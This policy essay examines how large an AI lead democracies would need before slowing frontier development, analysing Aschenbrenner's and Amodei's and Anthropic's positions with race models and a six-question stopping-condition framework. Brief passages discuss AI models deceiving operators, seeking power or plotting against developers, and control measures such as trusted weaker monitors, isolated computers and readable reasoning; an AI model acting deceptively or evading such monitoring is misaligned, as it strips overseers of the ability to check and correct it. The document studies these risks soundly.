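# How large an AI lead democracies would need before slowing down, and what would make them slow

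## The argument that a lead buys time, and what a usable stopping condition contains

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American governments of both parties have tried to keep the United States ahead. Supporters of this policy argue, among other things, that a country that is well ahead could slow down and make its systems safe before its rival catches up. Since 2018, companies, researchers and commentators have given very different answers, and often no definite answer, about how large the lead would have to be and what would make the leader slow down.

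In this debate, the frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. A lead is how far one country's or company's best systems are ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a US lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then reach the capabilities of American models released in 2028 only in 2029 or 2030.

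A month of lead represents a larger gap in capability when AI is progressing faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a period in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the first three months cover about 4 percent of that progress and the last three cover about half, so a three-month lead is small at the beginning of the period and very large at the end.

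### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the claim that careful development takes time. Much of that care goes into alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply look up why a system acts as it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this ignorance as the root of many AI risks and wanted more time for research into how models work internally.

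Extra time is worth little if nobody can use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei also sees a reason to hurry, because AI companies have begun to see recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Safety research done at human speed could fall far behind.

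Gan's model makes the value of time explicit. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best system and speed is the rate at which F grows. The term h stands for the danger of having such a system in use, k for the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, and S for accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the model's normal rate multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. Delay has a cost as well, because the world spends more months exposed to each system. If safety research yields nothing, delay only lengthens the exposure. With Gan's baseline numbers the benefit is larger, and one more month of delay at racing speed lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Those numbers rest on a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe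 at full speed, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the real danger.

The next claim is that a leader in a close race does not have time to slow down. In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States and China are evenly matched, it is rational for both to keep going because the economic and military value is so great. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled this idea mathematically. In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

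Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and its expected gain is then about s − Δ. If it accepts second place it can expect s(1 − e). The two amounts are equal when

s = Δ / e

and this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At the highest enmity in the model, e = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50 percent chance. Once Δ is as large as e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

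Later work suggests that a close race does not always rule out restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) concerns firms that share the risk of a disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of what is safe. At a low hazard they race, at a high hazard racing is no longer an equilibrium, and in between either outcome is possible. The claim that a close race rules out restraint is therefore strongest where the rivals think the danger is modest or cannot see whether the other side has stopped. In the ChinaTalk interview in early 2025, Amodei allowed that truly compelling evidence of danger might lead both governments to hold back, but did not think such evidence existed.

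The next step in the argument is that a leader who is well ahead has room to be careful. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, but only as a statement about what a rational leader could do. Evidence on what leaders actually do is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a Safe move, worth one step, and an Unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff but with a growing risk of a setback. Among the 338 participants, those who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, done after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses, and it is statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. It applies to pairs in which both players had just played Safe.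 When a participant had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction, toward choosing Unsafe more often. That is a problem for the argument, because a country that builds its lead by racing would be in the position of a participant who had just played Unsafe.

On this argument, democracies should first get well ahead. Amodei prefers to rely on holding the rival back rather than accelerating, because a country that accelerates reaches the dangerous systems sooner and has less time to be careful. The main tool for holding a rival back is export controls, which are legal limits on selling it advanced chips and chip-making tools. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) identifies the American rules of October 2022 as the decisive shift, with further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Testifying to the US Senate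 for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

Such controls do not fully stop a rival from getting advanced chips. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange between chips. Nvidia's H800 stayed within the limits by exchanging data more slowly, and many H800s went to China before the 2023 rules closed the loophole. A rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation shortens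 a lead without changing how many chips either side has.

Several American companies compete with each other at the frontier, but the argument treats "the democracies" as a single competitor, often without saying so. A company may be a year ahead of China and only two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. Amodei answers that a law can bind all Western companies at once, whereas no such authority exists over the United States and China. If he is right, a national lead creates room for caution only if a government uses it, or the companies agree to.

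### A lead for safety and a lead for dominance

Most people who want an American lead for safety also want it to keep authoritarian states from dominating. Anthropic's paper argues that surveillance and repression have always needed many human enforcers, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner begins with the military case. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to the technical advantage with which the American-led coalition crushed the Iraqi army in 1991.

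A state that wants a lead for the sake of dominance never has a reason to slow down, because a larger lead is always better and each month of slowing gives its rival a month to catch up. It does have some reason to make its systems controllable, since a weapon that disobeys its owner is of little use. But anyone who would give up part of the lead to do that has accepted the safety argument.

The two reasons conflict when the leader has to choose between slowing down for safety and keeping its distance from the rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts both reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, and developers must slow down enough to get through the present period safely. People who hold both views usually propose to give up part of the lead for safety work and keep the rest as a reserve, because they fear the rival's dominance. Amodei's example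 in the ChinaTalk interview was to give up six months of a two-year lead. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, this fear is represented by enmity, e, and the lead that permits full safety equals e. The more strongly an advocate warns of Chinese dominance, therefore, the larger the lead they should require before slowing down. Somebody who thinks a Chinese victory as bad as an AI disaster needs twice the lead of somebody who thinks it half as bad.

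Politicians often give dominance as the only reason to seek a lead. A Lawfare article quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed European-style regulation and said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation". Such a statement includes no point at which the race would ease.

### Six questions for a stopping condition

Critics say that the safety argument cannot be tested, and never leads to caution, unless its supporters describe a situation in which the leader would slow or pause. Such a description is called a stopping condition. A complete one answers six questions, which apply to each proposal discussed below.

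1. What is the measure of the lead? Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks on which capabilities a country is supposed to lead, by how much and for how long. The choice matters a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts its calculation from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, while Anthropic's paper puts American models at least several months ahead in capability. A country can be far ahead in chips and only a little ahead in models.

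2. How large must the lead be? "Clear" and "healthy" are not sizes. Without a figure, an advocate can always find the present lead too small.

3. How much of the lead may the leader spend? The answer fixes the reserve. It also requires an estimate of what slowing costs, and the cost can be lower than it looks. In Gan's model a company that halves the share of its computing power devoted to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

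4. What danger or capability starts the slowdown? Amodei writes in the November 2026 essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. This is a trigger, but it names no test result or incident that would bring about the change of belief. A trigger can also come too late. Gan's baseline places three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month period, so a rule that waits for obvious harm may leave almost no time to act.

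5. What must the leader show before returning to full speed? This is the resumption condition. In 2025 Amodei gave Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei did not offer the goal as a resumption condition, but with a definition of "most" it could serve as one. If a slowdown has no such condition, it ends when somebody loses patience.

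6. Who decides? A company can slow only itself, and its domestic rivals may not follow. A government can bind them all, but it needs the facts in time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on how the US government might run the development of human-level AI itself, recommends reporting requirements that take effect at regular intervals, and advises the government to keep the option of turning away from rapid development.

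The following rule is invented, and its numbers are arbitrary:

> The United States will slow frontier development when a federal testing institute finds that the best American systems are at least twelve months ahead of the best Chinese systems on a fixed set of tests, and that one of the American systems can do the work of an AI research team without help. The slowdown may use up to four months of the lead. It ends when outside examiners fail three times in a row to make the system deceive its operators. The Secretary of Commerce orders the slowdown to start and end, and decides whether to use any of the remaining eight months if the examiners are not yet satisfied.

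Anyone with the test results could tell in a given month whether this rule requires a slowdown, and could object if none came. That holds even though twelve months may be too much to ask for and the deception test may be too easy. The last clause is needed because the time limit can conflict with the safety standard, since the four months may run out before the system passes. Without that clause, the hardest decision would be put off until time had run out, which is the worst time to make it.

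The Lawfare article also quotes a slogan, "we can't let China get the upper hand," from advertisements for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The slogan settles none of the six questions, because a supporter could repeat it whether the United States was one month or ten years ahead, and whatever any test had shown.

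## Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024: two years of lead against two months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated how large a lead safety would require. In June 2024 he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* online, and he later started an AI hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). He thought that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, a level he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that superintelligence would follow by about 2030.

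Aschenbrenner said in *The Free World Must Prevail* that "a 2 year vs. a 2 month lead could easily make all the difference." With two months, he wrote, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race for fear that China would get there first. With a "healthy" lead (he suggested two years), it could "cash in" part of that lead to do extra safety work. Another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, gives ranges of one to two years and one to two months. He did not derive any of these figures.

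### Why a few months matter

Aschenbrenner's reasoning depends on how fast he expected AI to improve once it could do AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he pointed out that this research happens entirely on computers, so AI could take it over without robots or laboratories. He estimated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. Better algorithms had been cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, which compounds to a factor of roughly 100,000 over a decade. He thought automated researchers could make a decade of such progress in a year or less, which he called the intelligence explosion.

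He did not expect progress to speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, because they would have to share a limited number of chips for experiments. A millionfold increase in research effort might make progress only ten times faster. He credited his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling form of the objection, which is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the leading companies. Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that the hardest parts of a researcher's job might take a couple of years longer to automate.

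Suppose the intelligence explosion takes twelve months. If the leader is two months ahead, its rival starts two months after it does, and a three-month pause would put the rival ahead. A leader two years ahead could pause for six months, finish after eighteen, and still be done six months before the rival starts. If the same progress took five years, researchers would have more time for safety work even without a pause, so the two-year figure applies to the fast explosion that Aschenbrenner expected.

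### What the time would be for

In a footnote to *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner lists three uses for the margin. Researchers could take an extra six months for alignment during the intelligence explosion. If somebody invented a new weapon of mass destruction, AI systems could work on defences against it. Officials would also have time to think while the technology was changing every week.

He explains the alignment work in *Superalignment*. AI companies then relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The method needs raters who can tell good work from bad. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, no rater can tell whether the code contains a hidden security flaw. During an intelligence explosion, developers could move in less than a year from systems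 they can supervise to systems they cannot, and the consequences of a failure could grow from embarrassing to catastrophic over the same period.

Aschenbrenner's plan was to align the first, slightly superhuman systems with improved versions of existing methods, and then have those systems work out how to align their successors. He thought companies should be willing to commit a large fraction of their computing power to this work. So a country could use its lead by moving chips from capability research to alignment, without halting development. Automated researchers could also get a lot done in six months if each did a year's work in a few days, as he expected. But he worried that people would not know whether to trust what these systems reported about alignment, and human checking would not speed up nearly as much.

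Aschenbrenner wanted other defences in case alignment failed. Developers would keep the most capable systems on computers with no outside connection, use weaker but more trusted models to watch the stronger ones, and remove knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons from the training data. Some of these measures would slow development too.

### A government project and an offer to China

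Aschenbrenner did not think private companies could make these decisions. In *The Project* he predicted that the US government would be running AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies' relationship with the Defense Department might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, and he suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

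One of his reasons for a merger was that Western companies would have to coordinate to use part of the national lead for slowing down, and competition could instead push all of them to race through the intelligence explosion. A merger would end the domestic race and put the decision in a chain of command that answers to elected officials. Aschenbrenner was not confident that the government would handle this well, but he thought leaving superintelligence to start-ups was worse.

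Aschenbrenner considered an early safety treaty with China "fanciful". He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much from a secret crash programme. Cheating would gain a country far more if both sides had almost no weapons. An AI treaty is similarly vulnerable to cheating if a lead of a few months is decisive.

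He would therefore negotiate only once it was clear that the United States would win. China and other countries would give up their superintelligence projects and accept safety rules and limits on military uses. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs or use superintelligence to attack them. Aschenbrenner compared this to the bargain behind the nuclear non-proliferation regime. The terms would not limit the speed of American development, although they would remove the main reason to hurry.

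The timing of the offer is a weak point. Aschenbrenner expected countries to have a strong incentive to attack a rival's data centres before the rival pulled irreversibly ahead. If the United States waits until its win is clear to make the offer, China will receive it after the period when China has most reason to attack.

### The six questions applied to the essay

Aschenbrenner measures the lead in calendar time but does not say which systems or tests to compare. He estimates that America's advantage in algorithms could soon be as useful as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, which he calls a reasonably comfortable lead. At the rates he gives, human researchers need two years to improve algorithms tenfold, while automated researchers who make a decade of progress in a year need about ten weeks. A tenfold advantage would therefore shrink from a two-year lead to little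 more than two months once the rival had automated its own research.

Aschenbrenner treats a lead of one to two years as enough and a lead of one to two months as far too little. He does not assess leads in between, so a government six months ahead could not tell from the essay whether it had room to slow down.

Aschenbrenner also does not say how much of its lead the United States should keep in reserve. His examples are delays of three and six months, which would leave at least eighteen months of a two-year lead. His military argument could support a smaller reserve or a larger one. He thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive in war. If so, the United States could give up most of a two-year lead and remain dominant, but it could also lose the race by misjudging China's progress by a few months, which is a reason to keep a much larger reserve.

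The largest gap in Aschenbrenner's account is what would start the slowdown. In *The Project*, he imagines officials deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months. Their alignment measurements have become ambiguous, there are signs that the next generation of superintelligence might go wrong, and intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He presents this as the kind of decision a government must be ready for, but does not say what the officials should do.

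*Superalignment* comes closer to specifying a trigger for slowing down. Aschenbrenner suggests a possible red line that researchers could test, which is that a model's written reasoning must stay readable and reflect how the model actually reaches its answers. But in the same chapter he expects that models will almost certainly stop reasoning in readable language by the end of the intelligence explosion, because other ways of thinking are more efficient. Strictly enforcing this red line would therefore stop the explosion before it finished. He wants developers to keep such constraints as long as they can and drop them only if absolutely necessary, but he doesn't say what would make that necessary.

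His condition for continuing is stricter. Before each tenfold increase in capability, he wants "extremely high confidence" that the alignment methods will still work. Read literally, this makes slowing down the default, since developers could not go on unless they had evidence of safety. At the pace he predicts, they would need to meet this condition about every ten weeks. He leaves open what evidence would be enough, but lists that question among the highest priorities for research. He also expects a country with only a two-month lead to race on regardless.

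His most definite claim is that the US government would decide, acting through the project, though he does not specify which official could order or end a delay.

### How the forecasts had held up by 2026

Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On*, counted eight predictions in the essay about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May 2026 and eight about politics and the economy that had failed. The two-year lead depends on both kinds of prediction, because Aschenbrenner expected American companies to stay far ahead only if the country protected their secrets.

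He had also expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fall a couple of years behind the best private ones. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, judged that he was wrong to forecast that open models would fade. In June 2026 the leading Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were about three to six months behind the best private models. Edison would reconsider the verdict if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Claude did much of the research for the scorecard. Some readers disputed the grade, arguing that the best private models still had a clear advantage. They may be right, but a lag of three to six months is still much shorter than the couple of years Aschenbrenner expected.

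The narrow gap does fit one of Aschenbrenner's warnings. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months American companies would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China, ending the American lead. It is unclear whether they did. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might secure such a project, concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, but this does not show that anyone took the key breakthroughs. In the comments on *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), an evaluation carried out largely by Claude, one reader pointed out that no state-sponsored theft of models or algorithmic secrets had come to light. Another doubted that evidence of espionage would have surfaced so soon.

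China also had other ways to catch up. Edison cites the research group Epoch's judgment that DeepSeek made real advances in model design. Chinese companies may also have gained from distillation, which requires no break-in. Stricter security inside American companies would not prevent independent invention and would only partly hinder distillation. The secrets are also hard to keep. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that companies can store a trained model in one secure place, but knowledge of how to build one is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Aschenbrenner thought someone could pass on the essential recipe in a one-hour call. He wanted companies to accept somewhat slower progress in exchange for security, arguing that keeping 90 percent of their speed was better than having everything stolen.

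He also expected an all-out Chinese effort too early, if one comes at all. In the discussion of Harris's evaluation in 2026, one commenter saw no arms race. Another thought that Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but that their funding was tiny by American standards and that Beijing was holding them back by discouraging imports of Nvidia chips. These are forum users' impressions, but they agree that China had not mobilised as the essay predicted. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of the essay, warns that describing AI as a national race makes such a race more likely. If so, calls for a large lead could provoke a Chinese effort that would shrink the lead. The American government project that Aschenbrenner predicted had not appeared by June 2026 either, although a congressional commission had recommended one and his deadline had not passed.

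These results do not show how much lead safety requires, so two years may still be the right amount to ask for. But they make it much less likely that the United States can get that lead by protecting its companies' secrets. Edison concludes that such protection delays China's access to the technology but does not prevent it. The safety argument depends on gaining time, and a gap of three to six months provides little. The six-month alignment delay in Aschenbrenner's own example would have used up the entire lead Edison measured.

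## Amodei and Anthropic: a lead of one to two years, part of it to be spent

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei gave the example of spending six months of a two-year lead, the same numbers Aschenbrenner used. Amodei runs a company that would itself have to slow down. He and Anthropic returned to the size of the lead twice over the next fifteen months, and the figure stayed between one and two years. The proposal to spend part of the lead became vaguer in April 2025 and is missing from Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper.

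### Two years as the target and the limit

Amodei gave the six months only as an example, but he was firmer about the two years. He told ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, that a couple of years was the biggest gap he could imagine, that anything larger was not feasible, and that the United States should aim for two. He offered no calculation. Someone who believes a country can lead by two years at most has no reason to wait for a three-year lead before slowing down.

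The limit does not establish how small a lead would be enough. Amodei's example can be read in two ways, which give different answers for shorter leads, and he did not say which he meant. If the leader may spend a quarter of whatever lead it has, a one-year lead allows three months of safety work and a six-month lead allows about six weeks. If the leader must keep eighteen months in reserve, neither lead allows any.

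Amodei expected the lead to matter for only a short time, so the United States would have to use it within a few years of getting it. He thought the critical period would fall in 2026 or 2027, or in 2030 at the latest. He thought Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but called that almost irrelevant given how fast AI was moving. In the longer run, he wanted some kind of international governance of AI and hoped the United States could negotiate it from a position of strength. Because he expected the lead to last two years at most, he wanted Americans to start thinking about the terms of that governance right away.

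### How export controls would widen the gap

Amodei wanted most of the lead to come from export controls rather than from acceleration. He explained how the controls work in a public conversation with the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a couple of months after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington with a strong, cheap model. He said better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of AI capability about fourfold a year, but companies were still raising their spending about tenfold a year because better models were worth so much. Chinese companies could find or copy better methods, but without chips they could not match the spending.

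As a rough calculation from Amodei's figures, suppose that two countries start level and one cannot add any chips for a year. Its effective resources grow fourfold through efficiency alone, while its rival's grow fortyfold (ten times the spending, four times the efficiency). At fourfold a year, the country without new chips needs another 20 months to reach its rival's current position. The rival gains this lead without working any faster. A second year without new chips would stretch the lead beyond three years, so Amodei's two-year limit makes sense only if he expected some chips to get past the controls or spending to level off.

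Amodei expected some chips to reach China despite export controls. He cited estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, and he thought no export control would stop purchases or smuggling on that scale. But frontier companies would soon need millions of chips, and an order that large costs tens of billions of dollars and is hard to hide. He also wanted to stop sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell to China. The H20 was poor for training but good for running models, and newer training methods increasingly involve running a model many times.

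Theft could erase such a lead. A country that steals a finished model can run it without much difficulty, although Amodei thought using it to develop the next one would be substantially harder. To maintain a two-year lead, companies would therefore have to keep their best models from foreign intelligence services for two years. Amodei called this quite challenging but possible with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which were getting better at computer security. Anthropic was then at the second of its own security levels, which he described as strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company. Only the fourth and fifth levels were meant to stop governments. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that some of the most valuable secrets were a few lines of code, and that spies might already be getting them.

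### What the extra time was for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei suggested that if democracies had a clear lead as powerful AI approached, they might spend part of it putting interpretability on a firmer footing before going on. By powerful AI he meant systems that outperform leading experts in most fields and can work independently in very many copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought such systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they worked. Even a lead of one or two years, he wrote, could decide whether a working "AI MRI" for examining models existed in time.

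By this he meant a checkup that would very probably reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with the weak points in its safeguards. Anthropic was some way from having one. Its researchers had found over 30 million features (combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts) in the medium-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. They had traced only a small number of circuits, the sequences of steps by which features produce an answer, and had done so by hand. He expected a model to have millions. In a more encouraging exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams worked out what was wrong with it, some of them using interpretability tools.

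Amodei said he would bet strongly on a mature tool within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic had a more modest goal for 2027, that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027 and the mature tool in April 2030, the tool will be 28 months late. Using all of a two-year lead would not cover that gap, and using six months would cover about a fifth of it. The delay in Amodei's example could close the gap only if the tools were already nearly good enough, roughly as they would be if Anthropic met its 2027 goal.

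Amodei partly answered this by arguing that interpretability is not all or nothing, since each advance lets researchers find more of a model's problems. By April 2025 Anthropic could trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which anyone had been able to do a year earlier. At that rate, six months of work would be useful even if it left interpretability incomplete. But developers would then have to decide how good a partly working tool must be before they proceed, and Amodei gave no standard for that.

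A deadline could also make interpretability less reliable as a check. In a footnote, Amodei compares it to a hidden exam, which is informative only as long as developers do not train the model to pass it. He warns against checking a model too many times in one training run and adjusting the training after each result, because the check gradually loses its independence. A company with six months to pass the check and a rival catching up would be tempted to do this.

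Export controls on China do not delay American companies, so interpretability researchers gain time only if those companies then slow down.

### Amodei's doubts that anyone would slow down

Amodei told ChinaTalk that his plan "may be futile". In the April essay he went further, again in a footnote, writing that he was quite sceptical of any slowdown even among companies in democratic countries, because AI was worth so much money. He compared fighting the market head-on to trying to stop a freight train with a toe. He thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence emerged that autonomous AI was dangerous, but he had not yet seen any.

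The April footnote adds a condition to the argument. In the February interview, the lead seemed to be enough, and Amodei brought up compelling evidence mainly as something that might persuade the United States and China to hold back together. Under the footnote, even a country that is two years ahead needs that evidence before its own companies will slow down. Amodei thought the evidence was most likely to come from interpretability, which would require good tools, yet the slowdown was supposed to give researchers time to build them. The argument is not completely circular, since an immature tool might catch one model plotting against its developers long before it could certify that another was safe. But if the early tools find nothing, the companies have no reason to slow down, whether the models are harmless or the tools are too weak.

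Anthropic had slowed down alone before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. The race began anyway with ChatGPT, and he believed the delay had cost Anthropic real business. The episode shows that a company can accept a delay as long as the one in his example, but Anthropic was only delaying the release of a finished model, and it was then a small company with no product on the market.

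By January 2026 Amodei's public position was, if anything, more pessimistic. Stellar Moments reports that at that month's World Economic Forum he said he could not slow down to match the longer timeline of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. This suggests he thought the lead was still too small to spend. In that month's essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He still saw a path to "a slight moderation", in which export controls would give democracies a buffer they could spend on building powerful AI more carefully. This time he did not say how many months the buffer would last or how many of them to spend.

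In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought that slightly moderating AI development was far too little for a danger Amodei himself took seriously. He pointed out that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. Mowshowitz acknowledged that Amodei might privately favour this but feel unable to say so.

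Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to the demand for evidence. In 2023 Anthropic had written that signs of a very dangerous situation might be sudden and hard to spot, so developers should assume they could be in one until they had sufficient evidence that they were not. In the 2026 essay Amodei made much more significant action depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Ignorance, which had been a reason for caution, thus became a reason to continue. Amodei argues that rules written before anyone understands a danger tend to miss it, and he wants to know enough about the danger to write rules that could work. That is a fair point about detailed regulation but a weaker one about a pause, which requires much less knowledge of what might go wrong.

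### What Anthropic wanted the lead for in 2026

Anthropic has treated the lead differently in its statements to policymakers than Amodei has in his essays. In December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible". His written statement in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) does not specify how large a lead would be enough or include a plan to use any of it for safety work.

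In its May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, Anthropic writes that it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and curbs distillation. In the paper's favourable scenario, American models have that lead in 2028, and it is still growing. Anthropic does not propose in the paper to use any of the lead to slow down.

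It also says the lead would give democracies time to set rules and norms for frontier AI. The lead would deter aggression, strengthen American cyber defences and make the United States a more attractive ally, which would enlarge the market for American AI. It would also give Washington leverage over Beijing, and Anthropic thinks talks with China about AI safety have the best prospects when the American advantage is large.

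Anthropic comes closest to the older argument in a passage on what happens without a lead. It warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A larger lead would relieve that pressure, but companies and governments might still not act more cautiously. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding calls the paper dogmatic and doubts that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes.

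In the favourable scenario, American companies are still releasing models in 2028 that are as big an advance as Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026, and powerful AI is already used in finance, health care and computer security. This is the period in which Amodei's earlier plan called for extra care. The American lead could grow even if the leader slowed down, since a rival short of chips could still fall behind. But Anthropic attributes the growth to the American advantage in chips and does not mention any such caution. It also rejects the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. If the contest never ends, the leader never reaches a point where it has won and can safely slow down.

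The timing may explain some of this. The Decoder noted that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports. A company asking for tighter controls had little to gain by telling legislators that it hoped to use the resulting lead to slow down.

Anthropic's description of the present also makes the target look distant. The company put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. In its unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are "only a few months behind" in 2028. The United States was therefore closer to the bad outcome than to the good one, despite an enormous advantage in hardware. An analysis that Anthropic cites expected Huawei to produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, Chinese use of data centres abroad and distillation for keeping the models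 so close. If Anthropic is right, the gap should widen to a year or more once the government blocks these routes. If Chinese models still stay a few months behind, an advantage in chips produces a smaller lead than Anthropic thinks.

### How the answers changed

The table applies the six questions to the three texts that give a size for the lead.

| Question | ChinaTalk, February 2025 | Amodei, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
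|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of the lead | Calendar time, with no test named | Calendar time as powerful AI approaches | Months until China has similar AI capabilities |
| Size | Two years | One or two years | 12 to 24 months by 2028 |
| Amount to spend | Perhaps six months | "A portion" | None mentioned |
| What starts the slowdown | Having the lead; no particular danger named | The approach of powerful AI and, in the footnote, compelling evidence of danger | Nothing |
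| What ends it | Systems that are safe, with no test named | Interpretability "on a more solid footing" | Nothing |
| Who decides | Not stated, though a law could bind all Western companies | Not stated | Nobody, since no slowdown is planned |

The size of the lead hardly changed, but the plan for using it shrank. Only the February interview gives a number of months to spend, and only the April essay describes what the time should achieve. Together they come close to a usable rule, in which a two-year lead would allow a slowdown of up to six months, ending when interpretability reliably detects most problems. Amodei never combined them this way, and neither text specifies who would order the slowdown.

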